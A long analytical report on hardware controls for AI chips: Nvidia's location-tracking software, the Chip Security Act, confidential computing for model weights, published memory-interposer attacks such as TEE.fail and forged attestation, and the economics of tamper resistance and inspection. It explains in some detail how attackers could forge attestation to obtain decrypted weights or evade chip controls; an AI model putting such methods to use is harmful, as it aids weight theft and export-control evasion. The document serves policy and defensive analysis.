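In December 2025, news emerged that Nvidia had built location software and shown it privately. TRT World reported that the software used the confidential computing security features in Nvidia's newer chips and estimated a chip's location from communication delays to servers run by Nvidia. This strongly suggests that location checks didn't need entirely new technology, but it doesn't show how well they resist spoofing.

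Nvidia released the software as Fleet Intelligence, a tool that also helps data centres monitor temperature, power use and faults. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it can't disable a chip and that customers choose whether to install it. A smuggler could therefore choose not to install it.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers, collects data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. It works with three generations of chip, but only the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, provide attestation through it. For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the data seems to depend on software that the customer could change.

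### A unanimous vote and a softer bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 to approve an amended Chip Security Act, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Earlier that month, the Justice Department had charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, Asianet Newsable reported. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

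By then the bill no longer required electronic tracking. CBO's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), says the required mechanisms could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. CBO expected BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

Audits can work well if the inspector picks the chips. If 500 of a company's 10,000 chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see 100 chosen at random has about a 0.6 per cent chance of picking none of the missing ones (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). But the inspector has to confirm each chip's identity electronically, because smugglers relabel chips. The company can also ship the chips away the day after the visit.

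In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who leads the House bill, offered a new draft as an addition to the annual defence bill. In House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), audits and attestations count as security mechanisms alongside signals to a trusted landmark. Attestations would be available only where a US-headquartered company, one of its subsidiaries or another entity that the Commerce Department considered reliable vouched for the chips. The draft differed from the May 2025 bill in several other ways:

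| | Bill of May 2025 | Draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| What it requires | Location verification | Reliable verification that nobody has illegally diverted the chip |
| Reports of tampering | Compulsory for licensed exporters | The final rule "may include" them |
| Study of what tampering at scale would cost | Within one year | Within two years, then annually for three |
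| Changing how smuggled chips function | Part of the study | Not listed |
| Waiver | None | Available if the rules harm US competitiveness, subject to conditions |

The draft also says that it doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, shutdown outside permitted areas, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This addresses the complaint about back doors but leaves the department's other powers under export law intact. The restriction on hardware changes barely limits delay-based checks. Petrie told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents show its processors already contain the necessary key.

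Under the draft, a company could comply without any electronic check if the Commerce Department accepted audits instead. A company might still choose an electronic check because of its cost. A September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre, found that signals to a landmark were the cheapest option, according to Infobae, again citing MIT Technology Review. MIT Technology Review also considered them the hardest to evade.

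### Nvidia's new requirement and the defence bill

In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in its Fleet Intelligence software to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

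On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to some AI-focused cloud providers elsewhere outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that they must use the tool to verify their chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia will also check sites after delivery. Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. It gave no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties.

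Making future supplies depend on tracking should work on companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. It has much less influence over a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear, so checking new customers before a sale is important too.

By 11 November, the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Chip Security Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The House had passed its version without comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the act in the final package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). As of 4 December, Congress had not released or passed that package, although it has passed a defence bill every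 year for half a century. Eastland says the act requires "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so the final text probably still lets companies avoid electronic tracking.

Opponents were still trying to keep the act out of the NDAA. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that Congress put satellites under the export rules for weapons in 1998, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The column warns that chip buyers may also avoid American products. It adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 300,000 in the same period of 2025. Those sales are weak evidence against location checks, which would mainly affect buyers in other countries. The satellite example is more relevant, since a buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf might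 well prefer a chip that doesn't report to an American company.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae, it would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This would bring back the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out, and probably the argument about kill switches. It would also give smugglers a much stronger reason to attack the hardware, because they can ignore a failed location check but would have to defeat a licence check before they could sell a working chip.

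## Keeping model weights secret on machines others hold, 2023 to 2026

Someone who copies a model's weights from a single server has the whole model and can run it on any chips they like, whereas a smuggler who gets around a location check has only the chips in that shipment.

Developers nevertheless put weights on other people's machines. Many rent servers from cloud companies. Some customers, such as banks and governments, want a model on their own premises so that their data stays there. Some networks linked to cryptocurrencies let anyone join with their own server, wherever it is.

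Encrypting a model's weights protects them only in storage, because a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) points out that while an unprotected model runs, its weights and its users' prompts are readable in the server's memory and on its internal connections. The server's operator can therefore copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Nvidia first offered it for GPUs in 2023, with the H100.

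### The route from storage to the GPU

An Nvidia GPU can't provide this protection alone. It needs a server whose main processor (CPU) can run a confidential virtual machine, a complete software computer that the CPU hides from the server's operator. Intel calls its technology for this TDX, and AMD calls its own SEV-SNP. The weights typically travel as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the operator, but keeps the key.
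2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine. The CPU computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. Nvidia's driver, running inside the virtual machine, agrees encryption keys with the GPU and asks it for a signed report on its identity and firmware.
4. A verifier that the developer trusts checks the reports from the CPU and the GPU.
5. If both are correct, the developer releases the key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights.
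6. The virtual machine encrypts the weights again and passes them to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own memory.

| Where the weights are | Their condition | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's storage | Encrypted | The developer, until attestation succeeds |
| Server's main memory | Encrypted | The CPU, with a new key for each virtual machine |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | The driver in the virtual machine, and the GPU |
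| GPU memory | Readable, behind a firewall | No key needed |

The CPU's memory controller encrypts whatever it writes to the memory modules and decrypts whatever it reads back, using a key that the operator's software never has.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a shared area that the operator can also read. The driver encrypts data before putting it there, and the GPU collects and decrypts it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 keys for this traffic on the H100, 32 of which belong to the engines that move bulk data such as weights. The encryption method, AES-GCM, mixes a counter into every message, so the same data looks different each time it crosses the link, and the receiver rejects any recorded message that someone sends again.

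### What the attestation reports prove

The developer decides whether to release the key based only on the two reports. An earlier NVIDIA white paper says the company burns a unique private key into fuses in each H100 and destroys its own copies during manufacture. This avoids the kind of theft Snowden described at the SIM card maker Gemalto. Each time the GPU starts, it derives a second key for signing the reports from a secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware.

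The verifier sends a fresh random number, so the operator can't reuse an old report. It follows the GPU's certificates back to Nvidia and checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It then compares the report's measurements (up to 64) with Nvidia's list of correct values. A similar report from the CPU covers the virtual machine.

If everything matches, the developer knows that two genuine chips are running the expected software in confidential mode. The developer can't tell from the reports whose building the server is in, or whether anyone has attached a recording device to its circuit board.

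### Hopper and Blackwell

The weights have to be readable inside the GPU for it to compute with them. The H100 keeps them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. It doesn't encrypt this memory, but it blocks the rest of the server from reading the protected part.

Gu and colleagues tested part of this firewall by trying to read all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's main control area from the host. With the protection on, 99.78 per cent returned zero and 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia hasn't published what its control registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 1,042 matters.

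Accounts differ on whether Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts HBM. Asad and Grunseid say the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but the encrypted boundaries they then describe are all connections: the link to the CPU, the command channel and the links between GPUs. Nvidia's own account, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes the same encrypted connections and doesn't list HBM encryption as a feature of either Blackwell or Hopper.

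The confusion over whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM may come from a phrase in Nvidia's Blackwell white paper about keys that encrypt and decrypt "GPU memories". The H100 white paper contains nearly the same phrase, and the H100 leaves its HBM unencrypted. Until Nvidia says otherwise, it seems safest to assume that Blackwell does too.

Hopper and Blackwell differ most clearly in how they protect NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. At first, Nvidia's software let a confidential virtual machine use only one Hopper GPU, which was too small for the largest models. A later mode, Protected PCIe, gives the virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server but leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia did this for speed. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs.

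Nvidia's documents are also somewhat inconsistent about whether NVLink traffic is encrypted. The earlier H100 paper gave reading data from NVLink as an example of an attack that the chip's encryption would prevent. The 2025 paper states that Hopper's NVLink traffic isn't encrypted, but a few pages later it states that all traffic entering or leaving the GPU must be.

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
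| Link to the CPU | Encrypted, through a shared area | The same; the hardware can also encrypt the link directly, given a suitable CPU and software |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted in eight-GPU mode | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, behind a firewall | Nvidia's white paper doesn't list encryption as a feature |

The unencrypted links between GPUs probably expose users' data more than they expose the weights. When a model answers questions, each GPU usually keeps its own share of the weights, and the GPUs exchange intermediate results. During training, however, they also exchange updates to the weights.

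Gu and colleagues found smaller leaks on the link between the H100 and the CPU. The driver encrypted the content of its commands but not their headers, so an operator could see which commands were active and perhaps make the GPU repeat or skip some. The time a transfer took also revealed something about its size. None of these leaks exposed any weights, and the researchers reported them to Nvidia. But Nvidia's code for moving weights is closed source, so the researchers could only infer how it protects the weights.

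NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack of Vera Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell. This would suit models too large for eight GPUs.

### What the protection costs in speed

A developer is unlikely to use confidential computing if it halves the output of an expensive server. Asad and Grunseid ran the same work with the protection on and off, using a server with eight Blackwell B200 chips. The protection slowed question answering by about 1 to 3 per cent on a well-configured system, but standard software without the right settings was 30 to 40 per cent slower.

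Most of the larger loss came from the command channel. The CPU sends the GPU a stream of small jobs, and encryption raised the cost of submitting one from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. One model needed about 185 submissions for each step of its output, which adds

185 × 12.25 µs ≈ 2.27 milliseconds.

The step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it, almost exactly the predicted difference. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of jobs once and submitting it as a single job. In a synthetic test, this cut the time with protection from 2.41 to 1.04 times the normal figure.

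The slowdown from encrypting NVLink is harder to avoid, because it grows with the traffic between GPUs. It accounted for all of the 10 to 13 per cent slowdown measured in training. Loading a model also takes longer. At the measured transfer speeds between the CPU and the GPU, filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of memory would take about 52 seconds instead of 3.5, but the operator has to do this only when the model starts.

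Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims up to 98 per cent of normal performance on the newer B300. Across 14 combinations of load and prompt length, its table shows losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, with an average just under 4. Nvidia sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing, so independent tests would be welcome. Still, the two sets of results roughly agree, and both include unfavourable figures. Lost speed no longer seems a good reason to leave the protection off when a model is answering questions.

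Asad and Grunseid measured only the overhead of the protection and assumed that it works. They say it defends even against someone with physical access to the server, which is more than the chipmakers promise.

### What the makers exclude

Nertney and Mandakolathur distinguish "basic" physical attacks, which Nvidia's confidential mode is meant to withstand, from "sophisticated" ones, which are out of scope. Their example of a basic attack uses an interposer, a device inserted into a connection to record the signals passing through it. According to Gu and colleagues, sophisticated attacks include opening the package to probe the HBM or the wiring inside it, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

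That judgement is reasonable for most attackers, because HBM is much harder to reach than the circuit boards that Huang tapped in the Xbox. But anyone who succeeded could read the weights, and the cost of an attack is unknown because nobody appears to have published a serious attempt.

One of Nvidia's stated goals is to prevent interposers on the server's main memory from leaking data. However, Intel and AMD make the processors that encrypt that memory, and both exclude such physical attacks from their products' guarantees. They expect the customer to trust whoever runs the data centre. Researchers who build on these systems often accept the same limit. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Intel's TDX and an H100 to let a developer prove facts about a model, such as which data it was trained on. It excludes memory interposers and physically swapped GPUs from the attacks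 it considers.

A confidential server should therefore stop a dishonest administrator who works through software, but it offers much less protection against an owner who is willing to open the case.

### Three attacks on server memory

A server's main memory sits in sockets on the circuit board, where an attacker can fit an interposer without opening any chip. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used this method.

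The first two were Battering RAM and WireTap. Intel (2025) describes both as specific to its third-generation Xeon server processors, which use DDR4, an older type of memory. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 to interfere with the processor's memory requests. It exposed data protected by SGX, an older Intel TEE, and also undermined attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. WireTap only observed memory traffic, using equipment that cost about $1,000, and recovered an SGX attestation key.

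The third attack, *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, worked against DDR5, the memory in current servers. It cost less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools. An earlier study had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, and some companies had relied on such figures to argue that only a well-equipped laboratory could carry out the attack.

The design choice that failed was deterministic encryption. The CPUs use AES, which remains unbroken, but they encrypt a given value at a given memory address the same way every time. If m is the value, a the address and K the key, the encrypted form is

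c = E(K, a, m),

and nothing in this formula changes between one write and the next. An observer can therefore tell when a value repeats. If a program's secret affects which of a few possible values it reads, the observer can match the encrypted forms to those values and work out the secret without ever learning K. Kuhn's attack on the Dallas chip in the 1990s also relied on there being few possible values at each address. The link between the CPU and the GPU avoids this problem because AES-GCM includes a counter.

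Intel left the counter out because of the memory and time it would take on servers. Its earlier design for PCs had stronger protection, but for only 512 megabytes of memory, and servers needed up to a terabyte. In a simple scheme, an eight-byte counter for every 64-byte block would take up an eighth of the memory, or 128 gigabytes out of a terabyte. The processor would also need time to fetch and protect the counters.

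Chuang and colleagues tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 generation. Intel says its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors are also affected. The researchers took a fully updated Intel machine that attestation rated as trusted and extracted the key that certifies all its reports. They could use this key to sign a false report for any computer, including one with no protection. On AMD's processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even though AMD had recently added a feature to hide encrypted data from the operator's software.

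### How the failure reached Nvidia's GPUs

The researchers combined a forged CPU report with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer, and the software they tested, including a front end for language models, accepted the pair. They could then run AI work on a GPU with no TEE protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation, though they hadn't broken an Nvidia chip.

They didn't try to steal a developer's weights, but a developer who relies on the same two reports before releasing a key could be fooled in the same way. The key would go to an ordinary computer, which would decrypt the weights and save a copy, so the attacker wouldn't need access to the GPU's memory. Tying the GPU's report more tightly to a particular CPU would make this harder, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had extracted that CPU's own key.

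The same team attacked Secret, a blockchain network that ran programs on private data inside SGX. All of its validating machines shared one master key, so the researchers could get the key by attacking one machine. Pay-TV companies had made a similar mistake with their cards thirty years earlier.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Intel also told the researchers that an update couldn't change how existing processors encrypt memory. Chuang and colleagues expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

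Intel and AMD never claimed that their trusted execution environments (TEEs) stop physical attacks, but some customers use them as if they do. Some blockchain services chose TEEs so that nobody would have to trust the machines' operators. A developer who sends weights to a customer it doesn't trust is in the same position.

### Repairs and workarounds by 2026

Software attacks on these systems are also common. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP since 2022. But makers can usually fix such flaws with new firmware, and attestation can then show whether a server has installed it.

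Users have mostly responded to the memory attacks by trying to make sure that the server is in a safe place. According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain services are either adding checks that a machine belongs to a known cloud company or accepting only specific CPUs in secure buildings. A list of approved CPUs seems the stronger option, because a key extracted from any other CPU is useless. A delay-based location check would add little, since it relies on the same sort of key the attacker may have extracted.

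With these workarounds, the developer must again trust the operator. They suit a developer who rents from a large cloud company, which has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, but they don't help one whose customer insists on keeping the server and might want to copy the model.

The main improvement under way in early 2026 was to the link between the CPU and the GPU. Linux 6.19, released in February, included the first support for encrypting that link directly in hardware. Gu and colleagues expect this to reduce the risk that software leaves some data unprotected in transit. Encrypting the link doesn't change how the CPU encrypts main memory.

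A self-erasing enclosure like the one on IBM's 4758 would keep interposers out, but a whole server would be hard to cool inside one. A future processor could instead return to encryption that changes with every write. Chuang and colleagues think doing this for large memories needs more research.

### One theft against thousands of bypasses

Suppose a developer installs a model at 100 customers' sites, and each site has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of losing the weights. The chance that at least one site loses them within a year is

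1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63 per cent. After that the protection at the other 99 sites hardly matters, because the thief can copy the file as often as they like. Now suppose that a control on chip usage fails equally often at 100 equally large sites. On average, only 1 per cent of the chips escape it each year, and the other 99 per cent still follow the rule.

The same attack can therefore be a minor problem for a chip control but a disaster for the secrecy of model weights. Even an unreliable method may be good enough for a thief, because if each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 attempts give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

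The developer can make repeated attempts harder. A server must request the key again after it restarts, so the developer could investigate a customer whose servers restart unusually often or whose GPUs keep disappearing. This would help against methods like Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One, which needed thousands of restarts, but not against a forged report, which has to work only once.

A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, which limits the harm to its developer's business. The theft may matter for much longer if someone could use the model to build weapons or attack computer networks.

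### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, provides the most widely used scale for protecting weights. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop. The attackers' budgets are rough limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
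| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

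The equipment for TEE.fail would fit the budget in the first row. Budget alone overstates what amateurs could do, since the researchers were specialists and needed plenty of time with a server. But once specialists have published a method, less skilled people can follow it, as happened with cracks for copy-protected disks. A customer who holds the server also already has the physical access that most of RAND's attackers would first have to obtain.

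RAND recommended confidential computing as one of several measures. It also advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who can access them. Installing a model on customers' premises works against both of these. Given the evidence from 2025, developers who do so should assume that a determined customer could obtain the weights, and choose which models to install accordingly.

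## What tamper resistance can deliver for AI controls: the dispute since 2024

Researchers disagree about how well a control on chip usage can hold against a government that wants to unlock thousands of chips. The dispute began in January 2024 with the two reports that proposed licences for AI chips, Kulp's for RAND and *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for CNAS.

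Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, replied to both in April. He found the proposals very similar to digital rights management (DRM), the copy protection on films and games, and argued that they "must be near perfect to provide long term value". A state can buy many chips to practise on, extract the firmware and search it for flaws. It will probably also try to steal the source code from the company that wrote it. The iPhone's Secure Enclave had held up fairly well, but Rohlf expected a state to spend far more on defeating an export control than anyone spends on unlocking a phone.

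Rohlf wanted the cost of a bypass to be very high and to grow at least in proportion to the number of chips, but he didn't require every chip to withstand every attack. A design with a memory error in its shared firmware would fail this test, while one that made the attacker extract a different key from each chip, using custom hardware, might pass. His argument is therefore mainly about class breaks, and it requires the shared code, but not each chip, to be nearly perfect. That standard is still very hard to meet. The Xbox One's 19 kilobytes of start-up code met it for about twelve years, but most console firmware failed much sooner.

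Updates can make up for some weaknesses in tamper resistance. CNAS proposed a security module that would stop a chip from running unless its firmware was current, so owners would have to install fixes. This would protect chips that nobody has unlocked yet, but an attacker who has unlocked a chip may already have removed the update check. That is probably why Rohlf expected patching to be harder than usual.

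How secure a control has to be also depends on what it replaces. If a government adds one to chips it would have exported anyway, and someone breaks it, the government is roughly no worse off than before. But CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) reports that in October 2023 the Commerce Department asked for ideas about exempting chips from export controls if their hardware could limit the training of large models. Under such an exemption, breaking the control would give buyers unrestricted use of chips that a ban would have denied them. O'Gara and colleagues accept that governments might need extremely high confidence before lifting existing restrictions, but think hardware controls could at least make it less likely that the restrictions spread to more countries. Rohlf's standard seems right for a control that replaces a ban, but too strict for one added to chips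 that would be exported anyway.

Lennart Heim, who studies how governments can use computing power to regulate AI, supports the general approach but has asked for tempered enthusiasm. Heim and his colleagues judged, in one of several of their papers that Ansari cites, that nobody could yet use trusted execution environments to verify a workload in detail without directly observing the customer's code or data. They were much more confident about measures that need no new hardware. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, and can suspend the account. That makes them a good place to start, but they have no such records for chips that a smuggler or a foreign government keeps in its own building.

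### Which opponents each control is meant to stop

Some of the disagreement comes from imagining different opponents. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Roughly speaking, the holder has little reason to break the rule in a minimally adversarial setting, will break it only in secret in a covert one, and doesn't mind getting caught in an open one. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay from early 2026, matches each setting with a type of control:

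| Setting | Control claimed to be enough | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Firmware that uses the chip's existing security features | The holder doesn't try very hard; ready within months |
| Covertly adversarial | Tamper-evident hardware | Inspectors can occasionally examine the chips |
| Openly adversarial | Tamper-proof hardware | Three to seven more years of development, with enough money and help from chip makers |

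Ansari instead sorts attackers into three tiers, mostly by their resources:

| Tier | Likely attacks | Standard the control should meet |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding fees or reporting rules | Weak secure boot, disguised workloads, mistakes in the licence check | Bypassing costs more than complying; signed firmware and proper secure boot should mostly achieve this |
| Well-resourced groups in permissive countries | Side channels and fault injection on selected chips | Bypassing costs more than complying, even with laboratory tools |
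| States | Circuit editing, probing and full reverse engineering; back doors added during design or manufacture | Attacks leave evidence that someone can find later |

These two schemes can lead to opposite conclusions about the same opponent. Tamper evidence might be enough to restrain a state that wants to stay in an AI treaty, even if that state has some of the world's best laboratories. It achieves nothing against a smuggler, who may have only a small workshop, because no inspector will ever see the chips. Export controls may therefore need stronger hardware than a treaty would, even though smugglers are weaker than states.

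The tiers also shift as researchers publish new attacks. The 2025 attack on server memory needed less than $1,000 of equipment, so a company might soon be able to carry out attacks that Ansari expects only from better-resourced groups.

### What an unlocked chip costs

A simple model helps to compare the claims about cost. Let F be the cost of developing an attack and N the number of working, unlocked chips the attacker ends up with. Each chip costs p to buy and c to work on, and a share y of them survive the attack. The average cost of a working, unlocked chip is

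F/N + (p + c)/y.

Dividing by y accounts for the chips that the attacker buys and ruins. Suppose, for illustration, that the research costs $10 million, the attacker wants 10,000 working chips, and each chip costs $30,000. The other figures in the table are also illustrative.

| | Flaw in shared firmware | Physical attack on each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Work per chip (c) | $10 | $20,000 |
| Share that survive (y) | 100% | 50% |
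| Cost per working chip | $31,010 | $101,000 |
| Cost of 10,000 working chips | $310 million | $1.01 billion |

The firmware attack is worthwhile if an unlocked chip is worth more than $31,010 to the attacker, barely more than the chip's price. The physical attack is worthwhile if the chip is worth more than $101,000. A chip that earned $2 an hour after running costs and was never idle would bring in $17,520 a year. That would repay the firmware attack in about 21 months and the physical attack in nearly six years, by which time much better chips would be on sale. A commercial buyer would probably give up, but a government that couldn't get enough chips any other way might still pay.

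Ruined chips account for most of the difference. If every chip survived the physical attack, the cost would fall from $101,000 to $51,000. A design that destroys the chip when the attacker makes a mistake can therefore cost the attacker more than one that only slows the work.

This is also the best argument for the redundancy in Petrie's embedded off-switch. Suppose an attacker has to alter 10,000 circuits on each chip and each alteration has only a one-in-10,000 chance of ruining it. The share of chips that survive is

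0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

and, if c is still $20,000, the cost per working chip rises to about $137,000. But if the attacker found a flaw that all the circuits shared, c could fall to a few dollars and y return to 1, however many circuits there were. Petrie's remedy, several different designs on each chip, makes this less likely but gives the engineers more designs to get right.

Ansari considers it economically implausible to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, even for highly capable actors. The model only partly supports this, because a billion dollars is about what RAND assumes the most capable states could spend on a single top-priority operation. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. At $100 an hour for an ion-beam machine, $20,000 per chip buys 200 hours. Getting 10,000 working chips means attacking 20,000, which takes 4 million machine-hours, or about four and a half years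 for a hundred machines running day and night.

The model leaves out time and several other considerations:

- The attacker improves with practice, so c falls and y rises.
- Research costs matter much more to a small buyer. With only 100 chips to share them, they add $100,000 to each chip, but they almost disappear if somebody publishes the method.
- Buying 20,000 chips to end up with 10,000 may attract a supplier's attention.
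- The attacker may face punishment, and the research may fail.
- An unlocked chip may not run at full speed, and a later software update may lock it again.

The most important omission is probably the attacker's alternatives. If a comparable chip without the control costs $60,000, nobody will pay $101,000 to unlock a controlled one, so making the attack more expensive achieves nothing. Rohlf argued that a control gives no protection unless every chip fast enough to fall under the export rules has it, because a state will take the shortest path to the computing power it needs. That seems too strong while the alternatives are scarce or slow, but he also pointed to reports that China would start 18 semiconductor projects in 2024. Ansari roughly estimates that production of advanced chips will become too dispersed for a few countries to impose such controls sometime between 2032 and 2036.

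### Seals and inspectors

Ansari thinks designers should aim for tamper evidence instead of perfect resistance. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines accounts of declared nuclear material with site inspections, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. A registry would list who should have each chip, and inspectors would look for signs of tampering. The arms-treaty sensors that Anderson and Kuhn described in 1996 relied on the same approach.

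Large violations would be fairly easy to find. If a state has altered 10 per cent of its declared chips, a random sample of 29 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. If the inspectors recognise an altered chip only half the time, they need a sample of 59. Even if they have to cut each chip open and pay $30,000 for it, the whole sample costs under $1.8 million. Finding a violation that affects only 1 per cent of chips takes a sample of about 300, but a violation that small also gains the state less computing power.

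The calculation applies only to chips that inspectors know about, and chips are harder to find than nuclear material, which gives off radiation that can be detected at a border. An attacker who exploits a firmware flaw can also leave the seal intact, so inspectors would need to check the firmware too. Evidence of tampering would come too late to protect model weights.

Inspectors also need access. Ansari reports that one group of researchers found no technological hurdles to periodic data-centre inspections. Another group described a more demanding regime, with short-notice visits, destructive tests and monitoring designed to catch active deception, and said it was not yet feasible technically or organisationally. Rival governments may refuse even periodic inspections. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect chips that make verifiable claims about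 their own use to have their most distinctive advantages in international governance. But the chips can't completely replace inspectors until they are strong enough for an openly adversarial setting.

It is also hard to know what an untampered chip looks like. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, calls hardware auditability the biggest problem with using trusted execution environments for such monitoring. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) explains that users currently have to trust the chip maker's description, because commercial designs aren't open source. Ansari considers a back door inserted in the factory a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because it would affect a whole production run. Comparing a chip with others from the same run would not reveal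 the back door.

### A locked box around the server

An enclosure that detects when it is opened could protect an entire server, including the memory modules and circuit boards that attackers have found easiest to reach. A CNAS working paper from December 2024 argues that even an imperfect enclosure can deter attackers if tampering is expensive enough or risks destroying the chip.

There are at least three proposals:

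- If someone tampers with the enclosure in the FlexHEG design of Petrie and colleagues, the accelerator and its guarantee processor erase their secrets. The accelerator also permanently disables itself, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.
- Tamper Sec, a start-up, is developing physical protection that owners can add to existing high-performance servers.
- Earendil, another start-up, is working on hardware that would instantly and irreversibly destroy itself when someone tampers with it.

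*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* warns that retrofitted protection is more vulnerable than protection built into the chip. For instance, an owner could modify the server before the enclosure arrives. But a retrofit could protect large data centres years earlier.

Payment terminals are an encouraging precedent. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Makes a Chip Tamper Proof*, the card industry's rules require a tamper-proof case. But terminals are small, produce little heat and cost little to replace.

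Liquid-cooled AI servers are much better candidates for tamper-resistant enclosures than air-cooled ones, because their heat can leave through smaller openings. If a server with eight GPUs produces 10 kilowatts of heat, water that warms by 10°C as it passes through can remove all of it at about 14 litres a minute, which ordinary pipes can handle. Air that warms by 15°C would have to flow at more than half a cubic metre a second, and vents large enough for that would give an attacker an easy way in. The remaining openings in a liquid-cooled server still need protection.

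Maintenance is probably harder. Fans, pumps and memory modules fail and need replacing. If opening the box destroys the chips, a cheap repair could cost the owner $240,000 of GPUs. If authorised engineers can disarm the alarm, an attacker can bribe or impersonate one. Engineers' visits were the main weakness of the early bank security modules. Designers can reduce these visits by putting the parts that fail most often outside the box, as long as no secrets pass through them unencrypted.

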